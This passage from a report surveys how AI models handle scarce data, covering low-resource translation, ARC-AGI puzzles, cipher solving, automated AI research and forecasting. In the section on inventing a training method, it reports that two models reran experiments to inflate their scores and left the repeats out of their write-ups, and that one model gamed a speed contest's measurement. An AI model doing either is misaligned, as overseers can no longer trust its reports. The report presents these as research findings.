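| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4 | – | 58.2 |

Contamination can't account for most of these scores. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 20 without the book, so most of what the models used came from the prompt. Still, models may well have seen parts of Visser's book in training, since it is free to download. MiniMax found a very small amount of Kalamang material in its own pretraining data and suspected that its competitors had used more, which would fit their higher scores without materials. The risk grows as people post the test online, so *SIEVE* (2026), which also used the benchmark, left out sample questions.

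A longer extract didn't always help. Three models did better with the whole book than with half of it, one did about the same, and Llama 4 Maverick did worse. Extra pages can contain a word or rule the model needs, but they also give it more irrelevant text to search through.

The best chrF scores have stayed between 55 and 60 since 2024. It is hard to tell whether the models have stopped improving or the test can no longer measure their progress, because a good translation scores lower if it differs from the single reference. Several generations of stronger models have come out since GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025.

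Work from 2026 has focused on getting small models to use such materials better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on several varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, and on seven other little-documented languages, but not on Kalamang. Every prompt contained dictionary entries, a few sentence pairs and, where available, passages from a grammar. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several translations of each sentence, and training made those with higher chrF scores more likely. The larger model's chrF score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6.

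Fine-tuning the same model on the correct translations scored 60 on Romansh, compared with 52 for reinforcement learning. On five unrelated languages that neither version had trained on, the fine-tuned model averaged 9, compared with 27 for reinforcement learning and 18 for the model before any extra training. Fine-tuning had taught the model particular languages but made it worse at using a dictionary for others. Reinforcement learning had improved that skill even for new languages, though 27 is still a low score.

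### Explanations against examples

The early results seemed to show that a model could read a grammar and apply its rules, but Aycock and colleagues pointed out that nobody had separated the rules from the translated sentences printed among them. They split the book into its examples (sentences and word translations) and its explanatory text. The examples made up less than a fifth of the book. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of Gemini 1.5 Pro, either part alone or the whole book, and tested it on all 100 test sentences in both directions. They scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order, so the scores below aren't comparable with those above.

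| In the prompt | Length in words, roughly | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples only, neatly formatted with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word of the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

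Compared with the better of the two example-only prompts, adding 80,000 words of explanation raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 0.7 and lowered the score for translation into English by 0.3. For the prompt in the last row, a program picked the five examples with the closest match in spelling to each word in the sentence to be translated. This prompt was less than a hundredth as long as the book and scored higher than the book for translation into Kalamang.

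The explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the explanations also contain Kalamang words. For each prompt, they calculated what share of the distinct words in the test appeared in it, then fitted a straight line predicting the translation score from that share. Every prompt's score fell within the line's 95% confidence interval, so the share of words was enough to predict the score whether or not the prompt also stated any rules.

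This is good evidence that the explanations contributed little, but it can't rule out a small effect, especially with only 100 short sentences. When the prompt also contained the word list and 400 more sentence pairs, Gemini scored 43.7 translating into Kalamang with the whole book and 40.7 with only the book's examples. Translating into English, it scored half a point lower with the whole book than with only the examples.

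The task also didn't require a large language model. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics card. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but about six points lower than Gemini when translating into English. NLLB had already learned to translate some 200 other languages, so its performance also depended on pretraining. But for a language with a thousand sentence pairs, fine-tuning was a realistic alternative to a long prompt.

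Other studies have mostly agreed that grammatical explanations add little. Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages and, as Shaw and colleagues report, it did better in all but three cases with just a dictionary and sentence pairs than with the full grammar as well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) calls that study's translations into English from languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang "almost usable". In the 2026 experiments with small models, Šnajdr and colleagues repeated their training with one kind of material missing each time. Removing the grammar passages lowered the score for translation into Kalamang the least, from 34.6 to 33.2. Without sentence pairs it fell to 27.3, and without the dictionary to 26.3. The grammar was at some disadvantage, because each prompt had only two passages, which a program had chosen by matching spelling. A rule about word order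 may not share any words with the sentence it applies to.

### Kanuri, and a linguist with the same book

Shaw and colleagues suspected that a grammar book might matter more when translating sentences unlike those in the book. They chose Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad but little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar and extracted 2,001 sentence pairs from it. The grammar had never been digitised, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to have seen it. Native speakers translated two sets of 1,000 new English sentences, one about health and humanitarian aid. GPT-4.1 then translated samples from both sets, using a dictionary or glossary and either the full grammar or only its sentence pairs.

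The grammar didn't help on either set of Kanuri sentences. On the humanitarian set, GPT-4.1 scored 23.4 chrF with the full grammar and 24.3 with the sentence pairs alone. On the general set, it scored 17.7 and 19.2. All four scores are more than 30 points below its Kalamang score. The Kanuri sentences were long and realistic ("The vendor's prices were competitive, which is the difference between making a sale…"), while the Kalamang ones were short and simple. *Translation or Recitation*, a study of tests in very poorly documented languages, found that much of the variation in scores comes from overlap between training and test sentences and from exposure in pretraining. A score near 58 on Kalamang is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do on a health leaflet in another language.

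Human judges confirmed that the Kanuri translations were weak. They compared each one with a native speaker's version, and a score of 100 would mean they chose the two equally often. On the humanitarian sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 35 for meaning and less than 10 for fluency, with or without the full grammar.

A linguist who didn't know Kanuri translated 102 of the general sentences with the same grammar and dictionary, looking up each word and then the relevant sections of the grammar. The linguist's chrF score was 19.3, about the same as the 19.2 GPT-4.1 scored when given sentence pairs. If a trained reader can't get more out of the explanations, the book must be part of the problem. Linguists write reference grammars for other linguists, and these books can discuss a rare construction at length but leave out how people ordinarily phrase a request.

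*The Gold Medals In An Empty Room* introduces Camlang, an invented language whose combination of features is found in no real language, along with a grammar book and a dictionary designed for learning it. People who studied them correctly answered 87% of a set of common-sense questions written in Camlang. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 98% of the questions in English but only 47% in Camlang. So in 2025 a leading model still made much less use of a grammar than people did, at least when the grammar contained the information needed.

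### Tasks on which grammar helps

Translation scores may also be a poor measure of grammatical knowledge, since a translation with the right words and the wrong endings loses few points. Aycock and colleagues tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In the first, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words in the wrong order. In the second, it had to gloss sentences, labelling each part of every word with its meaning or function, such as "fish" or "object".

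For the word-order and glossing tasks, researchers replaced the book's explanations with a list of Kalamang's standard grammatical features, such as its word order, from the Grambank database. On the word-order task, Gemini did up to 3% better with the feature list and the book's examples than with the examples alone, and up to 8% better than with the whole book. On glossing, it labelled 46.1% of the parts correctly with the list and examples, against 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with only the explanations. The best system trained specially for glossing reached 45.2%. The gain over examples alone is tiny for a test of 97 sentences, but the gap between the feature list and the book's explanations is larger. Gemini could make some use of grammatical facts when they came as a plain list, and did worse when it had to find them in a long academic text.

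Later work has tried to separate finding a rule from applying it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired individual grammar rules with relevant sentences. According to *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), they found that models had trouble both picking out the right rule and applying complicated ones. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used invented languages so that models could not rely on memory. In Šnajdr and colleagues' summary, the models showed a measurable ability to learn from descriptions of grammar, and training on worked reasoning improved it greatly, but not for complex constructions.

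These results fit with the Swedish medication-error project, in which written rules worked better than examples. Those rules filled about a page, concerned a subject the model already knew and applied to nearly every report. In a 500-page grammar, only a few rules matter for any one sentence, and the model has to find and combine them in a language whose words are new to it. On the Bayesian account, a clearly stated rule should be strong evidence, but only for a model that can work out what the rule implies for the sentence it is translating. An example sentence needs less working out because it already combines words and endings in the right order.

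Models have also become much better at working out a language's rules from examples. *The IOL-AI Challenge* tested them on the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from a small set of data. The problems were new, and members of the official jury marked the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal.

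### What the fieldwork supplied

A pretrained model has already learned English and a good deal about how languages work, so a few hundred sentence pairs are enough for it to start translating. Almost all the information it needs about Kalamang has to come from the prompt, and so from what the linguist Visser recorded from speakers. The model also gets no feedback in these tests, whereas a linguist in the village can ask a speaker whether a sentence sounds right.

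Shaw and colleagues cite a count of only 1,904 languages with a grammar of at least 300 pages, out of more than 7,000. Even a good grammar leaves some choices that only speakers can make. The Kanuri translators found that some terms in the reference materials came from a different dialect than the one intended, and they disagreed about the most natural wording.

Aycock and colleagues recommend that people who want translation systems for such languages collect translated sentences rather than write more grammatical description. That would make the work cheaper, but someone still has to work with speakers to find out what each sentence means.

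## Puzzles, games and ciphers without precedent

Unlike Kalamang, which already had a grammar and a dictionary, a newly invented puzzle has no reference book. Its inventor decides how many examples to give, if any. Researchers build such puzzles to test how well a model learns something its training can't have covered.

### Measuring how quickly a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued against judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can reach almost any level of skill at one task, but the resulting system may be unable to learn a second. Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new situations differ from the practised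 ones. Suppose a person and a program start out knowing equally little about a card game. If the person plays well after fifty hands and the program needs a million, the person is more intelligent by this definition, even if the program later becomes the better player.

To measure this, a test needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and that require only knowledge everyone has. Chollet took a list of such knowledge from developmental psychology. People assume from early on that objects hold together and don't vanish, and that some things act towards goals. They can also compare small quantities and recognise simple shapes and positions. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles meant to require nothing else. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, each a pair of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver must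 find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

Here is a much easier puzzle of the same form, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
3 0 0    0 0 3     0 5 0    0 5 0     7 0 0    ? ? ?
3 0 0 →  0 0 3     5 0 0 →  0 0 5     7 7 0 →  ? ? ?
3 0 0    0 0 3     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 4    ? ? ?
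```

At least three rules fit the first example: move everything two cells to the right, turn the grid upside down, or mirror it from left to right. In the second example, the 5 in the top row stays where it is, which rules out the first two. Only the mirror is left, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 7, 0 7 7 and 4 0 0. Two examples are enough because the solver already has the idea of a mirror image and only needs to pick it out from a few other simple ideas.

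Computers did badly on ARC for years. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. Making language models larger did little to raise their scores.

Test-time computation, the work a system does on a problem after training, made a much bigger difference. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the puzzle it is solving. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 improved without changing any weights. They could propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it failed. The extra computation can be expensive. The 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than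 a thousandfold in efficiency, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a system learns efficiently in Chollet's sense.

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with half a minute for the first set. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on it (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. A system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers reached 54%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

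Part of that rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Each puzzle in the official test would still be new to the model, but the type of puzzle would be familiar, so the task would no longer be data-poor.

The foundation believes that this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much the material raised the model's score.

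### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can also take a task that models do well and make it unfamiliar by changing one rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They had models add numbers in bases other than ten, read programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. If a model has learned a general method for a task, it should do about as well under the new rule as under the old.

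In base nine, a column carries when its sum reaches nine. To add 75 and 48, a solver starts with 5 + 8, which makes thirteen, or one nine and four left over, and so writes 4 and carries 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 makes twelve, or one nine and three left over, so the answer is 134. A model that reverts to base ten will write 123.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. To check that the models understood the instruction, they also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base nine. They concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on habits tied to the usual rules. They acknowledged that base nine isn't new, and pretraining data certainly contains some of it. The test measures how well a model can set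 aside a much more common rule when told to.

All four models predate the reasoning models, so their scores are of historical interest. Later papers have built on the design. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) used base-nine sums to test models as judges. The judge received two worked answers, one correct and one presented as base nine but worked in base ten. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) included sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 in a wider set of problems, and broke the reasoning into parts to find where models go wrong.

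Commercial games now provide a harder version of the same test. A sequel usually keeps the original's general idea but changes many details. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy card game released after the model's training data ended.

### Games without instructions

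A prompt for base-nine arithmetic states the rule, and one for an ARC grid puzzle illustrates it with examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives the player neither rules nor examples. It consists of 135 small video games that a team of designers made for it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The model has to experiment to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, so nearly all the information specific to the game comes from feedback.

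Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected games that resembled existing ones. They also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

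The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level completed,

level score = (actions by the human baseline / actions by the model)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. The baseline is a middling result among the people who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total, so a player that matched the baseline on every first level and then got stuck would score 6.7% overall.

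At launch, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The models either failed or wasted many moves even on most of the tutorials.

Later results depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two kinds. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

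The next table lists the main scores by date. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Two later figures on the standard harness come from Zvi Mowshowitz's articles *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Date | Model | Test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
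| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | Chollet and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | 0.5% | ARC Prize Foundation |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, standard | 7.8% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, adapted | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | 79% | Mowshowitz |
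| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard | 70.3% | Mowshowitz |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, adapted | 100% | ARC Prize |

ARC Prize's results table also lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, presumably from an adapted run. On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither is close to a perfect score.

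### Memory, effort and practice

OpenAI drew attention to the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard harness to compare models fairly, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

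Both sides have a point. The adapted harness contains no hints about the games, and developers offer the same memory features for ordinary work. But a harness tailored to particular games can include a strategy designed by people. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Most of that gain must have come from the people who designed the strategy.

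For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. On the standard harness, it scored from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best standard result. TNW highlighted this comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still a very large gain for two months.

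Astra also learned the games from little experience. With the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. It kept notes on the rules and positions in a compact notation it made up during play. When another harness let it run code, it wrote tools for individual games. For a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go.

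Training on similar games may also have helped here. Developers could have generated many imitations of the 25 public games, although the foundation deliberately made the private games different and harder. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this practice helped. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence.

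Results on other games make it less likely that the models have merely mastered ARC. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models play a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the original *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That game is well known, so this is weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar games.

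ARC Prize calls Astra's result a milestone but not proof of general intelligence. In all of ARC Prize's games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. A player can therefore trust what it learns from a single experiment, and it knows when it has won.

### A single letter in cipher

Models have also solved puzzles that people had not solved. In autumn 2026, amateurs and professionals used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped solve most of those on it since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

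The best-known case is a coded 1809 military briefing to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, had only a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal. Church gave the scan to GPT-6 Astra, which transcribed the signs and worked out the code in about six hours. Different specialists usually do the transcription and the decoding, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

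A lone ciphertext is an extreme case of scarce data. A codebreaker would like to have other messages in the same cipher along with their solutions, but here there is only one unsolved message. The task is possible because the solver knows a great deal about everything except the key. A language model was trained on a lot of French, including French from Napoleon's time, and on a good deal of writing about how people used to build ciphers. That knowledge is in its weights, and the message is the situation data.

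Whether that is enough depends partly on the length of the message. Three coded letters, all different, could stand for "cat", "dog" or any other word with three different letters. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how much text is needed before only one sensible reading remains:

length needed ≈ information in the key / redundancy per letter

Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so identifying the right one takes 88 bits of information. English has a redundancy of roughly 3.2 bits per letter, so about 28 letters of ciphertext are enough in principle to determine the key. A cipher in which 150 numbers stand for letters, syllables and whole words has a key of some 870 bits, ten times as much, and solving it requires a much longer message.

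Above that length, a solver can check an answer without the original, because a wrong key is extremely unlikely to produce a page of coherent French about troop movements. A half-correct key reveals fragments of words, which suggest what the remaining signs mean. The model can therefore guess, use its knowledge of French to judge whether the text has become more readable, and revise the guess, thousands of times if necessary.

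The check fails below that length, and a disputed case from the same season may be an example. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved a two-line cipher, about 370 years old, in 44 minutes. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, took this as a sign that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing. One reader then linked to a document presented as a refutation, and another quoted an unsourced Wikipedia passage saying that the two lines don't appear where expected in the original 1653 book. When a text is this short, a reading that looks sensible is much weaker evidence of a correct solution than it would be for a full letter.

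In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen lists the conditions under which models do well on historical problems. It helps if experts have already identified the problem, the sources are digitised and writing code is useful. Breen considers it most important that someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution.

### Inventing a training method

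Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new post-training method, a task whose answers are much harder to check (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

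The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses in-context learning. After a failed attempt, the model receives feedback in its prompt, which improves its predictions. As *Test-Time Self-Distillation* explains, training then adjusts the weights so that the model makes those improved predictions without the feedback.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Epoch counts as no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35% without a correction for its method slowing down training. Sol seems to have achieved even the 15% by copying earlier methods it had access to.

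Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Both noted in their recorded reasoning that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

A decoded letter can be checked at a glance, but testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes hours of computing. Scores also vary randomly from run to run, so a small gain can be luck. When a run fails, it is hard to tell whether the idea was bad or the program had a bug, whereas a wrong letter in a cipher shows up in a particular word. With fewer and less reliable checks, the models had much less chance to correct their mistakes.

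Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble carrying out a method even when they had a full description of it. Epoch repeated the test with newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without attribution, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. These results come from a single task based on a single paper. Owen and Bye expect progress, since recent models already do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

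Faster checks seem to help. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. A training run takes about two seconds, so averaging 200 runs to remove most of the luck is practical. Fable found a real improvement, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. But Fable also exploited loopholes in how the contest measured speed, so someone still had to inspect its work. In an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents without internet access improved a training recipe but produced no fundamentally new method. All the ingredients that worked resembled published ones.

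Even an easily measured goal doesn't guarantee fast progress. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the research group METR found a clear acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. It found none in the records for seven optimisation problems, including data compression, chess programs and the training of small models, although improvements in all seven are easy to measure and language models had contributed to two. People have been refining the best solutions to most of these problems for years, and a model has to beat those solutions, not just find one that works.

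## Forecasting political events that happen once

A political crisis happens at most once, so forecasters cannot average out luck over repeated trials, and they learn the outcome only when it is too late to revise the forecast. The most important events may also have no close precedent. In tournaments with hundreds of questions about current affairs, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. But it is hard to judge from these tournaments whether the systems could warn a government of something that has never happened before.

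### Five reasons to expect surprises

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2026) that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but won't eliminate strategic surprises. He summarised the case in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). His argument has five premises, which are easier to judge separately.

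Analysts who forecast political events lack some of the facts they need. Intelligence agencies struggle to collect information about North Korea, and laws and classification rules keep other data out of reach. Some of the information they do get is false, and AI makes disinformation and deepfakes cheaper to produce. Training data, including synthetic data, reflects the past. Leaders also ignore warnings. In 1973, the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt wouldn't risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941, senior US officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Finally, as in weather forecasting, small errors in measuring the present limit how far ahead anyone can forecast, and governments, unlike the weather, react to one another's moves.

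| Premise | What is in short supply |
|---|---|
| Nobody collected the facts | Situation data |
| Someone falsified the facts | Reliable situation data |
| Training data covers only the past | Task examples |
| Leaders ignore warnings | Neither, since the warning exists |
| The future is open | Neither, since no data could settle the outcome |

In-context learning directly weakens only the premise about training data. A model that can reason from recent news in its prompt doesn't need training examples from many earlier crises of the same kind.

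AI might help a little with leaders' closed minds, because a war game about an improbable attack now costs almost nothing to run, but leaders can ignore its results too. The openness of the future limits human forecasters as much as machines, so it is no reason to prefer humans. It rules out certainty, but a forecaster can still be right to call one event more likely than another. Brenner goes further and calls the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", which is hard to reconcile with the record of people and models that regularly do better than chance.

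Brenner uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate the danger of relying on historical data. The United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the dangers of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had not placed offensive missiles there, since the Soviets had never done anything like it before. Brenner thinks an AI system that learned only from the past would tend to make the same mistake.

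The analysts lacked both precedents and photographs, and the lack of photographs mattered more. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of missiles at 2% based on precedent. A photograph of a launch site that is a thousand times likelier if missiles are present than if they aren't would raise that chance to 95%. Even a forecaster with a strong bias towards the past would revise its estimate. But 38 days without flights should leave the chance at 2%, because there would be no new photographs whether or not missiles were present. A good model could have pointed out that nobody had looked, and perhaps recommended a flight, but it could not have determined what the flight would find.

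### How a model makes a forecast

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs simple forecasting bots whose prompt it has published. The prompt contains the question, some background, the exact criteria for a yes, a summary of recent news and today's date. The model then writes how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no and one that ends in yes, and finally a probability. This is zero-shot forecasting because the prompt contains no solved examples. The news summary supplies the situation data.

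Most successful systems make several forecasts and combine them. If five runs give a president a 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 45% chance of leaving office this year, the median is 18%. The mean is 22%, because the 45% forecast raises it. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, uses a longer process, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

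Many developers also correct for habitual over- or underconfidence. The usual method, Platt scaling, adjusts the odds with two numbers, a and b, that developers estimate from past forecasts:

log(new odds) = a · log(old odds) + b

A correction that raises the odds to the power 1.5 changes a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, to odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Setting the size of the correction requires a record of resolved questions, but they can be about quite different subjects from the event being forecast.

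Searching for current facts seems to matter more than any of these refinements. In a live test, the error score of one system, AIA Forecaster, became 3.6 times as large when its developers removed its search tool, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compared forecasts of violence made from a model's memory alone with forecasts that also used retrieved news and event data. Retrieval improved the estimates of deaths and the overall scores for predicting escalation, particularly in monthly forecasts.

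Models can also do far more research than a person has time for. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, a professional forecaster who works with the company that built the agent, had doubted a year earlier that models could compete with the best people. De Neufville now thinks that models still seem to have worse judgment, but make up for it by grounding almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies and detailed analysis. People often use judgment only because that analysis would take too long.

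### The Brier score

A forecast of 70% isn't simply right or wrong, so researchers need a score that takes the probability into account. The most common is the Brier score,

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions.

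Whether an average Brier score is good depends on the questions. If events of some type happen with frequency b, a forecaster who always answers b will average b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore compares each model with a forecaster who knows only the base rate, the share of similar questions whose answer was yes.

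### Answers that leak into the test

The fairest test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but it can take months. Many researchers instead run a backtest, in which they restrict a model to information from before a past date and ask it about events that have happened since. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes two ways answers can leak. In feature leakage, the material given to the model contains information from after that date. In parametric leakage, a form of contamination, the model's weights already contain the outcomes.

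In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found many examples of later information leaking into tests of forecasting models. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with Covid-19. Some pages carry an old date but contain newer text. When given a suitable hint, a version of GPT-4o gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that took place after its stated training cutoff, though it may have guessed the date from earlier plans.

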